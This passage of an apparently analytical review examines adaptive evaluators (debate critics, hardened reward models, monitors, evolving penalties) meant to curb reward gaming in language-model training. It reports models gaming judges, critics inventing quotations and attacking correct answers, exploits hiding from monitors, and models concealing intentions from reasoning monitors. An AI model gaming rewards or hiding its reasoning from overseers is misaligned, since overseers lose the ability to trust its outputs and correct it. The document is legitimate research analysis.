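| An unrelated sentence | Yes | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The attack left out of training needed an average of 83 edits, up from 49, but it still almost always worked. In similar models that rank search results, training against one attack sometimes made another slightly easier. Closing the known gaps did little to close the others, which is a problem for the third premise if that premise means more than patching exploits one at a time.

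Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the hardened reward model. An AI judge compared its answers with those of a candidate trained on the ordinary reward model. It preferred the hardened-reward candidate's answers by 46.3% to 42.6% with the weaker of two KL penalties, and by 46.1% to 39.9% with the stronger. The hardened-reward candidate also drifted less from its starting model. These gains are modest and only indirect evidence about gaming, because the candidate trained on the ordinary reward model had also improved on the starting model, by 55.5% to 39.2%.

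### An adapting critic for a fixed judge

Kenton and colleagues kept the judge fixed and let the critic's argument adapt. In debate training, one copy of the candidate solves a problem and a second copy criticises the solution. The weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If a fraction r of the votes favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of r and the critic receives 1 − r. Both roles use the same underlying model, so any improvement in the candidate is also available to the critic. In principle, this addresses the fourth premise, since nobody has to find exploits by hand and write them down.

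In the ordinary runs, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as the solver learned to game them. In debate, their accuracy held roughly steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an exact answer check replaced the judge, so debate closed about 45% of the gap to the exact check. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the solver's accuracy staying near its peak afterward, because nobody knows when to stop training if there is no exact check.

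Part of that stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly also learns to game more slowly, so comparing the two methods at the same training step favors debate. The higher peak is harder to explain this way.

In preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic, which is also some evidence that the critic had to adapt. But those fixed critics were other models, so they may have been worse from the start. A cleaner test would freeze the trained critic and train a new solver against it. The same experiment would have settled the question about Hill's attackers.

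Adaptation also let the critic game the judge. The critic is rewarded like an evaluator that tries to catch candidates out. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was inclined to believe long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they also stop the critic from explaining subtle errors. Even when a prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, the reward eventually taught it to attack them, usually by finding fault with the wording of the problem. When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations.

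Kenton and colleagues consider gaming by the critic the default result of debate training unless designers restrict it. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. Even an honest critic may struggle to persuade the judge of the truth. One that Kenton and colleagues trained with access to the correct answers learned to recognise wrong solutions but made slow progress in persuasion.

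### Gaming that escapes the evaluator

The strongest objection to adaptive evaluators is that they may remove only the gaming they can detect. Wang and colleagues suggest that evaluators and candidates that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. This could happen under the selection rule. Suppose half of a candidate's work is honest and earns 0.6, 45% uses one exploit and earns 1, and 5% uses another and earns 0.9. If a monitor then learns to recognise the first exploit and cuts its reward to 0, the second exploit earns more than honest work and becomes the most rewarded behaviour.

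| Behaviour | Share | Change in one round without the monitor | Change in one round with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.50 | −0.098 | +0.128 |
| Exploit that the monitor recognises | 0.45 | +0.092 | −0.155 |
| Exploit that it doesn't recognise | 0.05 | +0.005 | +0.028 |

The monitor initially helps honest work recover. But the unrecognised exploit now grows about five times as fast as before, and because it still earns more than honest work, it will eventually become the dominant behaviour unless somebody finds it. Until then, flagged gaming disappears from the monitor's records while unflagged success rises, as in the Qwen Team's results.

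OpenAI reported in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while it continues to game the specification.

Whether an experiment could have detected such gaming depends on what it measured apart from the evaluator used in training.

| Experiment | Measure | Gaming it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coding monitor | Passes that the training monitor doesn't flag | Any shortcut missing from the monitor's list |
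| Evolving penalties | Benchmarks that other language models judge | Flaws that language models in general overlook |
| Auditor | Held-out tests, a sycophancy test and GPT-4's verdicts | Programs that fail honestly in appearance only |
| Hardened reward model | Comparisons by an AI judge | Flaws that this judge shares with the reward model |
| Debate | Exact check of the final answer | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |

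The debate experiment is the least vulnerable to this objection because its answers are numbers, which persuasive writing can't make correct. Accuracy held up as well as the judge's verdicts did, so the solver can't simply have found a subtler way to pass off wrong answers. This check isn't available for tasks without exact answers, which are the tasks Kenton and colleagues intend the method for.

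The Auditor's results on code are less conclusive. It lowered the gaming rate by 38.5 percentage points, but the share of programs that passed the held-out tests rose by only 1.3 points. If both rates describe the same set of programs, at least 43% of the final programs failed those tests without GPT-4 flagging them as gaming, compared with at least 6% under the reward model alone. Most of these are probably ordinary failures, since at least 65% of programs were in this group before reinforcement learning began. But the group would also include any exploits that GPT-4 missed, which people could check for by reading a sample of the programs.

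### Keeping pace, and signs of cycling

The fourth premise requires a long contest in which both sides keep changing, and few of these experiments had one. The hardened reward model and the Auditor were both fixed before the candidate trained, so neither could cycle with it. The Hacker and the Auditor could have cycled during their own contest, but the researchers designed it to prevent cycling and judged it mainly by the Auditor it produced.

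Dynalize provides more evidence, because Baldo and colleagues list the step at which each penalty began. In counselling, 11 penalties began in the first 100 steps and 9 in the second 100, the last at step 187. For stories, the number fell from 11 to 4. Quality stayed above that of the runs without penalties, so the updates kept up with the exploits reasonably well over 200 steps, but new exploits in counselling showed little sign of running out.

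Some of the new penalties also seem to repeat earlier ones. Five of the twenty in counselling, from steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern unrequested explanations of why an exercise or a topic matters. The candidate may have kept producing forms of the habit that the existing descriptions didn't cover, or GLM 5.2 may have kept describing one habit in different words and the check for duplicates missed this. In that second case, a reply could receive several penalties for a single flaw.

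The one clear case of a retired penalty returning is in story writing, where a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25, dropped out, and came back at step 45 with a new description. Dropping a penalty when nothing triggers it saves the judge some work but makes it easier for the old exploit to return, as the inspection game would predict. The Qwen Team adds patterns to its monitor's list and describes no such rule for removing them, which should make returns less likely. Baldo and colleagues tested the final counselling candidate against all 20 penalties, including the retired ones. It triggered fewer than two per reply on average, while the candidate trained without penalties triggered more than four. Most of the retired habits had therefore not become common again by step 200.

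Kenton and colleagues tested directly for cycling by matching solvers and critics from different points in training. Solvers improved until about 40% of the way through training, and critics until about 25%. After that, neither side showed consistent gains or a clear cycle. However, they only matched versions separated by at most 5% of the training run. The solver from the end of training was never matched against a critic from the middle, so the test can't show whether it had lost the ability to answer objections that critics had stopped raising.
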